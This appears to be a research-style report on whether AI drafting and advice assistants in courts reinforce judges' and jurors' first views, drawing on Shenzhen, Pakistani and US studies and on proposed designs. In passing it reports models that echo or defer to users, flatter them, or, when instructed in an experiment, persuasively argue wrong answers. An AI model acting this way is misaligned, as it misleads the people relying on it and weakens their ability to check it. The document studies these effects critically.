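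Not all of these changes are due to order, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. With no arguments to consider, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its less common answer 8% of the time. Two runs could therefore disagree in up to 15% of trials (2 × 0.08 × 0.92), so order may have had no effect on this model. The comparable version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its less common answer 3% of the time. Two runs should disagree in at most 6% of trials, but reversing the order changed the winner in 18%, which is much better evidence of an order effect.

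A model can also seem independent because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Suttle and Lillis suspected this of the small version of GPT-5, which changed its answer in 58% of trials but was among the judges that the stronger advocate influenced least. They tested this by giving each judge only an argument against the conclusion it had reached on its own. The small model switched sides about 80% of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched less than 20% of the time.

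If better arguments can change which party a model chooses, they may also get more space or firmer wording in its summaries. A judge who read such a summary would then start with a view of the case that partly reflected how much each side had spent on lawyers. This is a guess, because Suttle and Lillis measured only the models' choices. Judges who read the arguments themselves can also be persuaded, and Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows whether they are more or less persuadable than the models. Finding out would require running the same experiment on judges.

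### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these experiments, and a literature search found no comparable tests of them. The summary studies are the most out of date. Alessa and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo and other models that were small or old even when their paper came out, so a current model would probably distort reviews less often than they found.

The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gives some reason to expect weaker order effects in newer models, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify a rating also made the order effect worse. To know how its assistant behaves, a court would have to test that model with the court's own instructions, and test it again after each update.

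Even better models will have to leave things out. Two weeks of testimony can run to several hundred thousand words, so a two-page summary has to drop more than 99% of them. Whether the light in the car park is worth a line depends partly on what the case turns out to be about. The light is crucial if Parry's defence is that he wasn't there, but it hardly matters if he admits he was there and says he had come back for his coat. An assistant that summarises the file before the defence is clear may leave out a detail before anyone knows that it matters.

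## Does drafting or talking with an assistant entrench a judge's first view?

If a judge asks an assistant to write up the decision she is leaning toward, the draft may make her more confident in that decision and in the evidence behind it, even though the assistant recommended nothing. An experiment with real judges found mixed evidence for this. Results are clearer from experiments in which people formed a view and then heard from an AI. They became more confident when the AI agreed and often changed their answer when it disagreed. But these experiments didn't measure how people rated the evidence.

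### The judge decides and the model writes the reasons

The courts of Shenzhen, China, use a language model to help write judicial opinions. According to Liu and Li's *How do judges use large language models?* (2025), the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning based on it, and the judge revises that reasoning to produce the final judgment.

Suppose a judge sitting without a jury is trying Parry. She reads the file, provisionally decides that he is guilty and enters that decision into the model. It returns four pages explaining why the customer's identification is credible, how the gate log supports it and why the neighbour is probably wrong about the time. She corrects a date, softens a sentence about the neighbour and signs.

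Liu and Li draw on behavioural research to argue that having a model draft from a judge's conclusion may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. They expect this pattern to last however much the technology improves, because judges, not machines, will remain accountable for decisions. Since a judge must decide for herself, the model starts from her conclusion and its draft can't serve as a second opinion.

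The researchers' own experiment with real judges produced what they call "mixed evidence", so entrenchment through drafting is a reasonable hypothesis but not an established effect.

Older experiments without AI give some reason to expect that an assistant would entrench a judge's first view, because people in them came to see the evidence as supporting the verdict researchers had assigned them. A judge who revises an AI draft rereads the argument for her own verdict at least once, in a more polished form than her own.

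Judges wrote one-sided reasons for their decisions long before they had language models, so the question is whether a machine's draft entrenches a judge more than writing the reasons herself would. It might entrench her less, because someone who has to invent each argument, as Engel and Glöckner's interns did, may persuade herself more thoroughly than someone who skims a finished text.

But writing can also expose a bad decision. American judges sometimes say an opinion "won't write" when they can't find good reasons for the result they had settled on, and they may then change the result. A language model can nearly always produce something that reads like good reasons, so a judge who would have got stuck on the neighbour's alibi might instead receive a smooth paragraph about it and move on.

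### What entrenchment would look like

The linear example of a coherence shift can be adapted to a drafting assistant. In the original version, the assistant pushed the juror's leaning by a fixed amount, whatever she thought. A drafting assistant pushes a judge in whichever direction she already leans, so the fixed push r becomes a share of her leaning v. If that share is a quarter, then

v = 0.05 + 0.5v + 0.25v

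which gives v = 0.2. That is twice the leaning of 0.1 that she would reach alone, and each evidence rating moves 0.1 toward guilt instead of 0.05. If her initial ratings had averaged −0.05 instead, her leaning would have settled at −0.2, and the ratings would have moved just as far toward innocence.

In this model, an assistant that only echoes the judge never changes a verdict, because it strengthens her leaning without reversing it. If judges start out evenly split, their average leaning doesn't change either. A researcher who compared conviction rates with and without the assistant would find no effect, even though the assistant had doubled every coherence shift. The numbers are invented, but real studies of verdicts may also completely miss the effect of an assistant that agrees with every judge, even though they can detect one that recommends outcomes.

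### How widely Shenzhen's judges use the system

Shenzhen's courts introduced the system for all civil and commercial cases in June 2024 and later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. By 31 August 2026, it had assisted with more than 700,000 cases and the drafting of 678,000 documents, according to *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a white paper about the system. Elsewhere, 23 courts in 11 provinces are trying out its functions, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026).

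The system's design matches the pattern Liu and Li describe. 吴 explains that the system drafts a document after a hearing from the judge's own findings of fact, application of the law and outcome, and is not allowed to generate a conclusion at the press of a button. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, the president of China's Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role.

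However, before the judge decides, the system also extracts names, dates, amounts and evidence from the file, summarises the disputed issues and outlines the hearing. It has helped judges read the files in 609,000 cases, and some reading that could take a whole day now takes tens of minutes. Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, told Newsgd that "it is the judge who makes the ruling". Even so, the judge's first view may rest partly on the system's account of the file. If the same system then writes reasons for that view, its draft will probably fit its earlier summary well, and the judge could mistake this fit for a sign that she was right.

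Revising the draft is the judge's main chance to notice that the reasons don't hold up, and she may have little time for it. Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about three per working day, up from 495 the year before. The 2025 figure was 261 above the Guangdong average, according to Zheng in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. Many of these cases are presumably routine, and a judge can check a simple debt ruling quickly, but a disputed identification would take longer.

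The system records its analysis and the judges' actions, so the courts could measure how much judges change the drafts and how often they reverse a decision after reading the reasons for it. Few reversals would be ambiguous, because the first decisions might have been good. But if judges who write their own reasons reversed themselves noticeably more often in similar cases, that would be fairly good evidence that the drafts remove a useful check.

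The white paper reports that the appeal rate fell by 48% and the rate at which higher courts changed decisions or sent them back fell by 65%. It attributes these declines to other reforms as well as AI, including more specialised trial work and changes in how the courts manage cases, so the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to the AI system. A randomized experiment in Pakistan comes closer to isolating the effect of AI.

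### What Pakistani judges asked JudgeGPT to do

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested JudgeGPT, an assistant they built with Pakistan's judiciary that draws on the country's statutes and court rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. One group received the assistant and training in using it for judicial work, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the general course. Only about a quarter of the judges were already familiar with language models.

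Judges trained to use the tool used it about four times as much as those who received it with only the general course. In the chat logs, judges mainly asked it to clarify legal concepts and to help them draft.

Training also moved judges toward using the assistant for limited tasks, such as improving or summarising a text, and away from having it write whole texts. Trained judges asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are more likely to be invented and take longer to check. Mehmood and colleagues think the limited tasks are more likely to preserve the judge's control over her work.

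The change is less clearly good when the concern is entrenchment. A judge who pastes in her own paragraph on why the neighbour is unreliable, and asks for better wording, gets the same view back in clearer prose. If she had asked an open question about how courts treat alibi witnesses, the answer might have included a ruling that troubled her, though it might also have cited one that doesn't exist. Training that makes an assistant safer to use may therefore also expose the judge to fewer challenges to her view.

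Districts that by chance had more of the trained judges with access to JudgeGPT resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, a district resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Judges did not report systematically longer hours on research or administration. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality rose slightly.

The researchers also examined judgments from before and after the experiment. The judges with JudgeGPT produced more text that a classifier labelled as AI-generated, but how they wrote about gender or religion showed little sign of systematic change. Some change might have appeared if AI drafting strongly reinforced judges' existing prejudices about women or religious minorities, so this is mild evidence against one version of Liu and Li's worry. We can learn little from it about leanings in individual cases, because a judge can become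 much too sure that a particular witness is lying without writing anything prejudiced.

Pakistan's trial judges are fact-finders, since they hear witnesses and decide what happened. The experiment measured their use of the tool and their attitudes, output and writing, but the judges did not rate evidence.

### Why appeal rates can't reveal a coherence shift

The slight fall in appeals is weak evidence that JudgeGPT left the judges' reasoning intact, mainly because a coherence shift can grow without changing the outcome. In the invented trial, the assistant that recommended conviction enlarged the juror's shift, but Parry would have had the same verdict to appeal without it.

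Even when a larger shift changes who wins, the number of appeals may stay the same, because every civil case has a losing side. If an assistant caused equal numbers of plaintiffs and defendants to lose cases they should have won, there would be no more losers than before.

Losing parties also decide whether to appeal partly by reading the judgment. Suppose one judge writes that the customer was far away in poor light and the alibi had some force, but that she convicted on balance because of the gate log. Another writes that the customer was clear and careful and the neighbour was vague. Parry's lawyer has more material for an appeal in the first judgment, although the second may reflect the larger coherence shift. An assistant that helps judges write confident, tidy reasons could therefore reduce appeals while making the underlying reasoning worse.

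Reversals are not a much better measure. Appeal courts usually give weight to the trial judge's view of the witnesses, because she saw them and the appeal judges did not. The appeal judges also learn about the case partly through her written reasons. If she misjudged how well the customer could see, they would probably leave the error alone.

Appeals fell slightly, and they would probably have risen if judges had started signing obviously defective AI drafts in large numbers. But the fall could have happened whether coherence shifts shrank, grew or stayed the same.

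### When an AI agrees or disagrees with a first view

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test of entrenchment. In the study, 81 people read short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation, supposedly from an AI, that either confirmed or contradicted their choice, and decided again. Each person judged eight cases, and the recommendation agreed with their first choice in half of them.

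Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement but barely moved after disagreement. Whether the AI's voice sounded human or mechanical made no difference.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but the decisions don't fit that description very well. People with a strong confirmation bias should dismiss an AI that contradicts them, and these participants deferred to it almost half the time. It is also unsurprising that people rarely change an answer they have just been told is right. The researchers would have needed some cases without AI to find out whether agreement entrenched participants' views. Agreement stopped most revisions if people who simply think again revise 10% of their diagnoses, but none if they revise only 1%.

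The confidence results are more relevant, but they also combine different reactions. The average after disagreement includes both people who switched and people who held firm. Some may have become less sure and others more sure, leaving the average almost unchanged.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier work that supports the effect on confidence. In studies of numerical estimates, advice close to people's own estimates made them more confident but barely changed the estimates. In another study, agreement from a partner raised people's confidence more than disagreement lowered it. People also gained confidence from several agreeing opinions, even when the later ones added no new information. An AI draft written to support a judge's decision is an extreme case of this, since the judge herself supplied the opinion.

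None of this work establishes a coherence shift. The diagnosis experiment did not measure how strongly participants thought each symptom pointed to each disease, so their greater confidence may have come from re-reading the symptoms or from not working alone. Most participants were friends and acquaintances from the researchers' networks judging conditions they knew little about, whereas judges have more reason to trust their own first view.

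### How much should agreement count?

Whether extra confidence is a mistake depends on how independently the assistant reached its view. Suppose a judge's first view is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and an assistant that reads the files independently is also right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to hers. The table compares this assistant with two others: one that repeats her view in a random half of the cases and judges the rest independently, and one that always repeats her view.

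| | Independent | Echoes half the time | Always echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it agrees with her | 820 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Chance that she is right when it agrees | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| Her mistakes that it disputes, out of 100 | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Her correct decisions that it disputes, out of 900 | 90 | 45 | 0 |

Agreement from an independent assistant should make a judge much more confident in her view, but agreement from one that always echoes her shouldn't make her any more confident, because it would have agreed anyway. A drafting assistant told to write up her verdict belongs in the last column. She probably knows this if she thinks about it, but the draft gives her new paragraphs of reasons and may not feel like a repetition of her own view.

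The middle column, where the assistant sometimes defers to the user, is perhaps the hardest to deal with. The assistant's agreement is some evidence for the judge's view, but weaker evidence than it appears, and the judge can't tell when the assistant deferred.

Disagreement helps the judge only if she can tell a good objection from a bad one, or if the assistant is more accurate than she is. Using the table's figures, if she changed her mind in 45.7% of the disputed cases, as the people diagnosing patients did, the independent assistant would lead her to correct about 41 mistakes and make about 41 new ones. Real assistants also read the same files as judges, so a misleading document may fool both. In that case, even an independent assistant's agreement deserves less confidence than the table suggests.

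### Talking it through

A conversation gives an assistant more opportunity to persuade than a single recommendation does. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers told the model to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

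When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that a track record made no real difference without feedback.

In the first experiment, which included feedback, participants' confidence also shifted during the final conversation. It moved by an average of 45 points toward the position of a model that had been right so far, and by 30 points toward that of a model that had been right half the time. The previously reliable model was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as when it argued for a true one.

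Judges are closer to the participants who got no feedback. Nobody tells the judge whether Parry really took the cash box. If an appeal court upholds her decision, she learns mainly that her reasons were acceptable. A judge could therefore use an unreliable assistant for years without learning to distrust it on questions of fact, although she would soon notice if it invented cases.

People often gave up their first view after talking with the models, so these results don't suggest that conversation always entrenches it. That was partly because the questions were puzzles that most people had little basis for answering. In the first two experiments, the last conversation was also about the question each participant was least sure of. But the fourth experiment ended with a question that participants felt confident about, and language models persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 65% for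 human advisers.

For a judge, it matters who chooses the position the assistant argues for. The researchers chose it in these experiments, but in ordinary use the judge's own questions often determine it. If she asks why the neighbour might have got the time wrong, a good assistant will mention that people round times off, confuse one evening with another and want to help people they like. These points all count against Parry. If she had asked why the customer might have picked the wrong photograph, she would have received an equally good list that favoured him. Either way, she comes away with more reasons to discount one witness, even though the assistant has said nothing false and hasn't taken a side.

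An assistant can flatter a judge without agreeing with her. Jones and colleagues list agreeableness among the features of language models that could lead people to trust them too much, and they found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. But in their experiments, a flattering model could be arguing against the person's opinion. A judge might be told that her question was very perceptive and then abandon a sound view. The finding is also only a correlation. The researchers did not assign some models to flatter, so people who were already being persuaded may have received more compliments. The experiments measured people's answers and their confidence in them, but not how they rated the separate considerations on each side.

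Checking an assistant's answer may not protect people either. In *Confirmation bias*, a study of how well people can supervise AI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants long answers written by GPT-4 and had them research the claims online. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers even when those answers were wrong, whether they had researched on their own or also received guidance from the model.

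Some of that extra confidence may have been reasonable, since most of the claims supporting a wrong answer can be true, and confirming them is some evidence for the answer. But a judge who checks an AI draft by confirming that each cited page exists and each quotation is accurate would have the same problem, because every sentence about the customer could pass that check and the draft could still overstate the certainty of its conclusions about him.

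### Two judges and one chatbot

In *Ross v. United States*, appeal judges on opposite sides drew support from ChatGPT. A trial court had convicted a woman of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car on a 98°F (about 37°C) day. In February 2025, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals decided two to one that the evidence was insufficient. LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that both the majority and the dissent discussed their use of ChatGPT, which led to a concurring opinion about the use of AI.

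A central issue was whether the trial court could rely on common knowledge about the danger to the dog. According to the National Law Review, both sides used ChatGPT "to bolster their arguments". That is consistent with people using chatbots to support views they already hold, but it doesn't prove it, because the published opinions can't show what the judges thought before they consulted ChatGPT or whether its answers made them surer. The judges might have written the same opinions without it. Both opinions disclosed its use, so each side could at least respond to the other. A trial judge working alone with an assistant can't count on such a response.

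Nobody knows how common such consultations are. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of American federal judges, which covered specialised legal tools as well as ChatGPT, Claude and other general assistants. Of the 502 judges selected, 112 replied. Judges who use AI may have been more willing to answer, or those who use it quietly may have been less willing.

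### Jurors who consult chatbots

Jurors must base their decision on the evidence and instructions they receive in court, so a juror who privately asked an assistant about Parry's case would normally be breaking the rules. A limited search found no court ruling or major news report documenting a sitting juror asking a chatbot to assess the evidence.

In the closest case, a court clerk told the judge during jury selection for a Georgia murder trial in June 2026 that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared its answer with others in the group. The judge held the person in contempt, released the whole group and postponed the trial until November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026). Prosecutors say the defendant shot her husband, and she says he killed himself. A chatbot's account of that dispute could have given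 several prospective jurors the same leaning before they heard any evidence.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that jurors don't use AI. The Georgia case came to light because the person told others. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) says that no civil verdict had been reported overturned because of jurors' use of AI, but suggests that such use has probably gone undetected. A court that learned of it would still have to find out what the juror asked, what the AI answered and how that affected the deliberations.

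A chatbot may also entrench a juror more than a web search would, because she can describe the witnesses and ask what to make of them. A search might give her an article on eyewitness memory, while a chatbot can discuss the customer at the far end of the car park. But the chatbot has only the details she mentions, and if she leans toward guilt, she may unintentionally leave out that it was dusk.

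### Points the judge had missed

An assistant can also tell a judge something she doesn't know. In the default judgment study by Worledge and colleagues, the assistant helped students notice when a plaintiff had asked for too much. In *Judging AI*, a judge describes wanting to try AI for summarising evidence, drafting factual findings and reviewing the chambers' own work. Such a review could reveal a gap that everyone in the office had missed because they had read the draft too many times.

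In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read arguments GPT-4 had written for both possible answers. This didn't make them more accurate overall, but it did help on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. It presumably made them less accurate on some of the others, perhaps by making them doubt correct answers. The researchers measured the probability people gave each answer, but not the weight they gave each argument.

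Raising a point doesn't guarantee that the judge will give it proper weight. The participants studied by Mischkowski and colleagues often sought out contrary evidence and still interpreted it to fit the view they already favoured. A judge may similarly ask an assistant for the best argument in Parry's favour, read it carefully and feel more certain because she found an answer to it.

Whether the assistant changes her view probably depends largely on the kind of point she missed. If the assistant points out that the gate log is dated Tuesday and the theft was on Wednesday, she can check the date, which stays the same however confident she is of Parry's guilt. If it suggests that the customer was too far away to be sure, she has to judge how far is too far, and a coherence shift can most easily affect that kind of judgment. Assistants should therefore be better at correcting mistakes about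 the record than at weakening a settled view of a witness.

The risk of entrenchment also depends on when the judge uses the assistant. If it reads the file independently before she has decided, it has a real chance of changing her mind, for better or worse. If she asks it for a draft after deciding, its task is to support her decision. On present evidence, this later use is more likely to entrench her view, although courts often regard it as safer because the decision is her own.

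An experiment could test this by having judges rate the evidence in a case and decide it provisionally. They would then be randomly assigned to write their own reasons, revise an AI draft supporting their decision, revise an AI draft supporting the opposite decision, or do an unrelated task for the same length of time. All would then rate the evidence and decide again. If the ratings of judges given a supporting draft shifted further toward their first decision than those of judges who wrote their own reasons, the AI draft would be adding to the entrenchment that writing already causes. If both groups' ratings shifted equally but only the judges who wrote their own reasons sometimes changed their decision, the harm would be that judges using a draft lose the chance to discover, while writing, that they can't justify their decision.

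## Can an assistant be designed to reduce coherence shifts?

An assistant might reduce coherence shifts by changing what a judge or juror sees, when they see it, or what they have to do before deciding. There is little evidence that such designs work. Most of the experiments measured decisions and had mixed results. The most relevant test that measured evidence ratings found no detectable effect. Recent rules on AI in court mainly concern accuracy, disclosure and who makes the decision.

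### Considering the opposite

The best-known remedy, which predates AI assistants, is for someone who has reached a conclusion to imagine briefly that it is wrong and ask how the evidence would look if it were.

Suppose the juror in Parry's trial at first gives the identification a likelihood ratio of 4, because she thinks the customer would pick out his photograph 80% of the time if he was the man at the gate and 20% if he wasn't. As she becomes surer of his guilt, her 20% estimate falls to 8% and the ratio rises to 10. To consider the opposite, she has to picture a different man at the gate, in poor light, and a customer trying to match him to a photograph. She may then realise that 8% is too low.

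Simon argued in 2004 that understanding this kind of reasoning makes it possible to design procedures that reduce errors at trial. Carbone's experiment came close to testing such a procedure. It had mock jurors write down the flaws in each item of evidence, but this had no detectable effect on their evidence ratings or verdicts.

That result doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Even if half of the roughly 250 students in his main analysis had received the instruction, the experiment could reliably have detected only a reduction of about 0.6 points or more, when the average shift was about one point. The instruction also differs from asking people to consider the opposite conclusion. A juror can write "it was dusk" beside the identification, decide that this hardly matters and still believe that Parry is guilty. If she imagines that he is innocent, she has to explain why the customer chose his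 photograph.

General appeals to be careful seem less promising. Carbone's warning that students would have to justify their decision had no detectable effect either, and a €100 prize didn't stop Engel and Glöckner's interns from favouring their assigned side. Neither measure directed people to a specific judgment to reconsider. An assistant could ask about a particular item at a chosen moment, so the remedy is worth testing again with AI.

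### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

An assistant could also leave out the recommendation and list the evidence on each side. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a version of this in 2023 called "Evaluative AI". His system would identify the most plausible options, give evidence for and against each, and let the user choose which to explore. In Parry's case, it might list the photograph as evidence for guilt, with the distance and the dusk as reasons to doubt it, then do the same for the neighbour's alibi.

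An assistant that makes no recommendation doesn't directly push the juror toward a verdict. Presenting each piece of evidence with its weaknesses might also keep the evidence from merging into a single story. Simon and Read trace biased reasoning to networks dominated by beliefs or links that are wrong or have too much weight, so both changes address a plausible cause.

An early test of Miller's framework was disappointing. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) had people estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. He randomly assigned participants to five groups. One had no help, one saw a recommendation, one saw evidence for and against, and one saw both the recommendation and the evidence. The fifth, which represented Miller's framework, had two buttons that revealed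 the evidence for and against on request.

Participants received £3 and a bonus of up to £6 that depended on their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. An answer of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the person earns more than the median and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if not, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, which earned no bonus.

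The framework did not significantly improve the estimates. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, but every form of AI help influenced how they decided.

Le and colleagues got a better result in an experiment that Kornowicz summarises. Participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from six features. Those who received evidence for the different options made better decisions than those who received recommendations, without taking longer, and they engaged with the evidence. The results could differ because Le and colleagues used fewer features and more rounds, and showed some evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to click for it.

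Earlier studies of explanations without recommendations also had mixed results. Kornowicz describes one by Gajos and Mamykina in which the explanations led to better decisions and helped people learn, and another by Carton and colleagues in which explanations from an AI less accurate than the participants had no benefit.

These experiments concern decisions about incomes, house prices and similar matters, not verdicts. Kornowicz measured probability estimates, decision time and mental effort, but not how strongly participants thought each characteristic pointed to a high income. So his results don't show whether lists of points for and against change how people rate evidence.

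His design also shows how hard it is to avoid making a recommendation. The system calculated how far each characteristic moved its prediction up or down and displayed the results in text and a bar chart. By comparing the bars on the two sides, a user could work out roughly what the system would have recommended. A legal assistant that scored the identification at 9 and the alibi at 3 would have the same problem. It could avoid this by describing each weakness in words and leaving the scoring to the juror, though its wording could still favor one side.

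Users may also read a balanced list in a one-sided way. The students who decided the libel suit against Jack Smith saw both sides' arguments, and their ratings still moved toward their verdicts. If an assistant lets users choose what to open, a juror who suspects Parry might never open the evidence in his favour, or might read it in a way that fits her leaning, as the participants studied by Mischkowski and colleagues did. Showing both sides together before the juror has a firm view would be safer, but she might still come to discount one of them.

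### Hiding details that shouldn't matter

An assistant could remove details that shouldn't affect the decision. There is a good case for trying this because, in experiments without AI, irrelevant details such as the death of an accused student's brother changed how people interpreted the evidence.

Removing such a detail wouldn't stop coherence shifts. In the linear example, hiding the source of the push toward guilt would reduce each rating's movement from 0.15 to 0.05. Some movement would remain because the relevant evidence would still make her lean toward one verdict.

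The largest use of this idea is in California, where the law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) tested an early redaction tool in one large American district attorney's office. Prosecutors first read a redacted report and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, they saw the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. They had to explain any change.

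Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the cases with a redacted review and 52% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with redaction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4. If the charging rate without redaction were 52%, that interval would correspond to a rate with redaction between about 39% and 60%. So the pilot found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed a substantial one.

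The study was also not a true randomized trial. The researchers selected cases at random, but supervisors could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the redacted review. The office's charging decisions over the previous six years had shown little sign of racial bias, so the study was unlikely to find a benefit from removing race.

Other studies suggest that this bias is small or absent in some settings. In *Race and Class*, Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019) gave 467 prosecutors case descriptions that varied the defendant's race and social class or omitted both, and found no detectable effect on charging. *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?* found no racial discrimination by grand juries, which decide whether to prosecute, when jurors saw defendants' names but not their race. Like the redaction pilot, both studies measured decisions to prosecute, not evidence ratings.

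A much larger trial should give a clearer answer on charging. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered it as *Blind Justice*, almost the same title as the pilot study, and planned for about 49,000 cases at five sites, with roughly 34,000 receiving a redacted review. It mainly tests whether redaction narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) say in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* that the trial has recently concluded, but they don't give its results.

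Their own study tested how well redaction hides race. The current tool, bc2, uses a language model and helped prosecutors review at least 119,030 California cases in 2025. In tests on police reports from across the United States, it left a name, an explicit mention of race or a prohibited physical description in 3.3% of narratives. Even perfect redaction leaves clues. The researchers tested how well a statistical model could tell which of two arrests in the same county was of a non-white person, when the other was of a white person.

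| Information available | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| After the redactions state law requires | 70% |
| After bc2's additional redactions | 63% |
| Only the alleged offence and other basic facts | 53% |

bc2 does better than the legal minimum because it also removes locations and details such as hair and eye colour. But those details sometimes matter. If the customer described a fair-haired man and Parry's hair is black, redacting hair colour would remove some of the best evidence in his favour. California's second, unredacted review guards against this, but it also reveals the suspect's race before the final decision.

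Walia and colleagues also warn that a prosecutor who knows that most suspects in her county belong to one group might assume that everyone in a redacted report does, and treat them all more harshly. A judge who knows that an assistant hides criminal records might similarly assume that every defendant has one.

### Recording a first judgment

A court could require judges to record their own view before an assistant shows them anything. This would preserve at least one judgment that the AI hadn't influenced. In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong and less accurate when it was right, so the benefit depends on how often the AI is right.

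Delaying the advice has a similar limitation. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants who received a recommendation only on request or after a wait relied less on wrong advice, but their decisions were no better overall than those of people given a standard AI explanation. These results concern decisions, and ratings of evidence might respond differently.

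Recording a first judgment could lead people to defend it. The redaction pilot provides some evidence on whether this happens, because prosecutors recorded a preliminary decision and had to explain any change.

| Preliminary decision | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or probably charge | 187 | 95 |
| Dismiss or probably dismiss | 49 | 85 |

The prosecutors reversed themselves in 144 of 416 cases, or 35%. They dropped 34% of the cases they had first meant to charge and charged 37% of those they had first meant to dismiss. Recording a view therefore didn't keep them from changing their minds, but it may still have made them less likely to. They also saw new evidence before the final decision, and no comparison group read the redacted report without recording a view. Prosecutors in such a group might have changed their minds in half of the cases.

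The explanation requirement may also have affected the first decision. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors who were unsure may have chosen "probably charge" to avoid explaining a later change from dismissal to a charge. A judge who knew that an assistant would question every reversal might also start with the view that was easiest to abandon.

In experiments without AI, asking people for an intermediate judgment did not measurably enlarge the coherence shift, which is somewhat reassuring. This remedy is also awkwardly linked to redaction. If prosecutors see the full file before making their final decision, redaction can affect the outcome only if they retain some of their first impression, formed from the redacted file.

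To reduce coherence shifts, an assistant could ask a judge to rate each item of evidence when she first reads it, before she has a firm leaning, and show her those ratings again before she decides. Recording her verdict comes too late, because by the time she has read the file and decided that Parry is probably guilty, she may already have raised her rating of the identification.

Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes something close to this in *Invisible Judgments*. An AI system could record a judge's tentative view after a first reading and show it to her later. If the judge's later analysis matches that view exactly, the system would prompt her to ask whether she is rightly confident or has never tested the view. The system could also compare her framing of the issue with the parties' briefs and point out facts she seems to be assuming without support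 in the record.

She warns that a badly designed prompt could strengthen a judge's first instinct, or give the judge the false impression of having dealt with a bias. The proposal is about views and assumptions in general, and it hasn't been shown to change verdicts or evidence ratings.

Showing a judge her old evidence ratings would let her see whether they had changed. Carbone's students tended to misremember their original ratings as close to their final ones, and a record would correct that mistake. Asking for early ratings isn't enough by itself, because participants in the standard experiments rated similar evidence beforehand and their ratings still shifted.

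The assistant would also have to ask the judge how strong the identification is as evidence, rather than how likely it is to be right, because the gate log can reasonably change only the second answer. If she changed her estimate of how often the customer would pick Parry's photograph when someone else was at the gate, that would be a useful warning of a coherence shift. The old rating could act as an anchor, though, so a judge who returned to it might just be copying her earlier answer. A fair test would include cases in which she had since learned something that justified a change, such as that the customer needs glasses.

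### An assistant that argues the other side

A more forceful assistant would argue against whatever the judge currently believes. If she leans toward convicting Parry, for example, it would make the best case for his innocence.

The linear example shows what this could do. A drafting assistant that agreed with the judge added a share of her leaning, v, to the push toward her verdict. An opposing assistant subtracts a share, c:

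v = 0.05 + 0.5v − cv

This gives v = 0.05/(0.5 + c), and each rating moves by half of v.

| Strength of opposition, c | Leaning | Movement of each rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.017 |

At a strength of 0.5, the judge's leaning is 0.05, exactly the average of her initial ratings. Every item still seems more incriminating to her than it did at first, but the opposing arguments cancel the effect of these inflated ratings on her leaning. A researcher who measured only the leaning might therefore wrongly conclude that the assistant had removed the bias.

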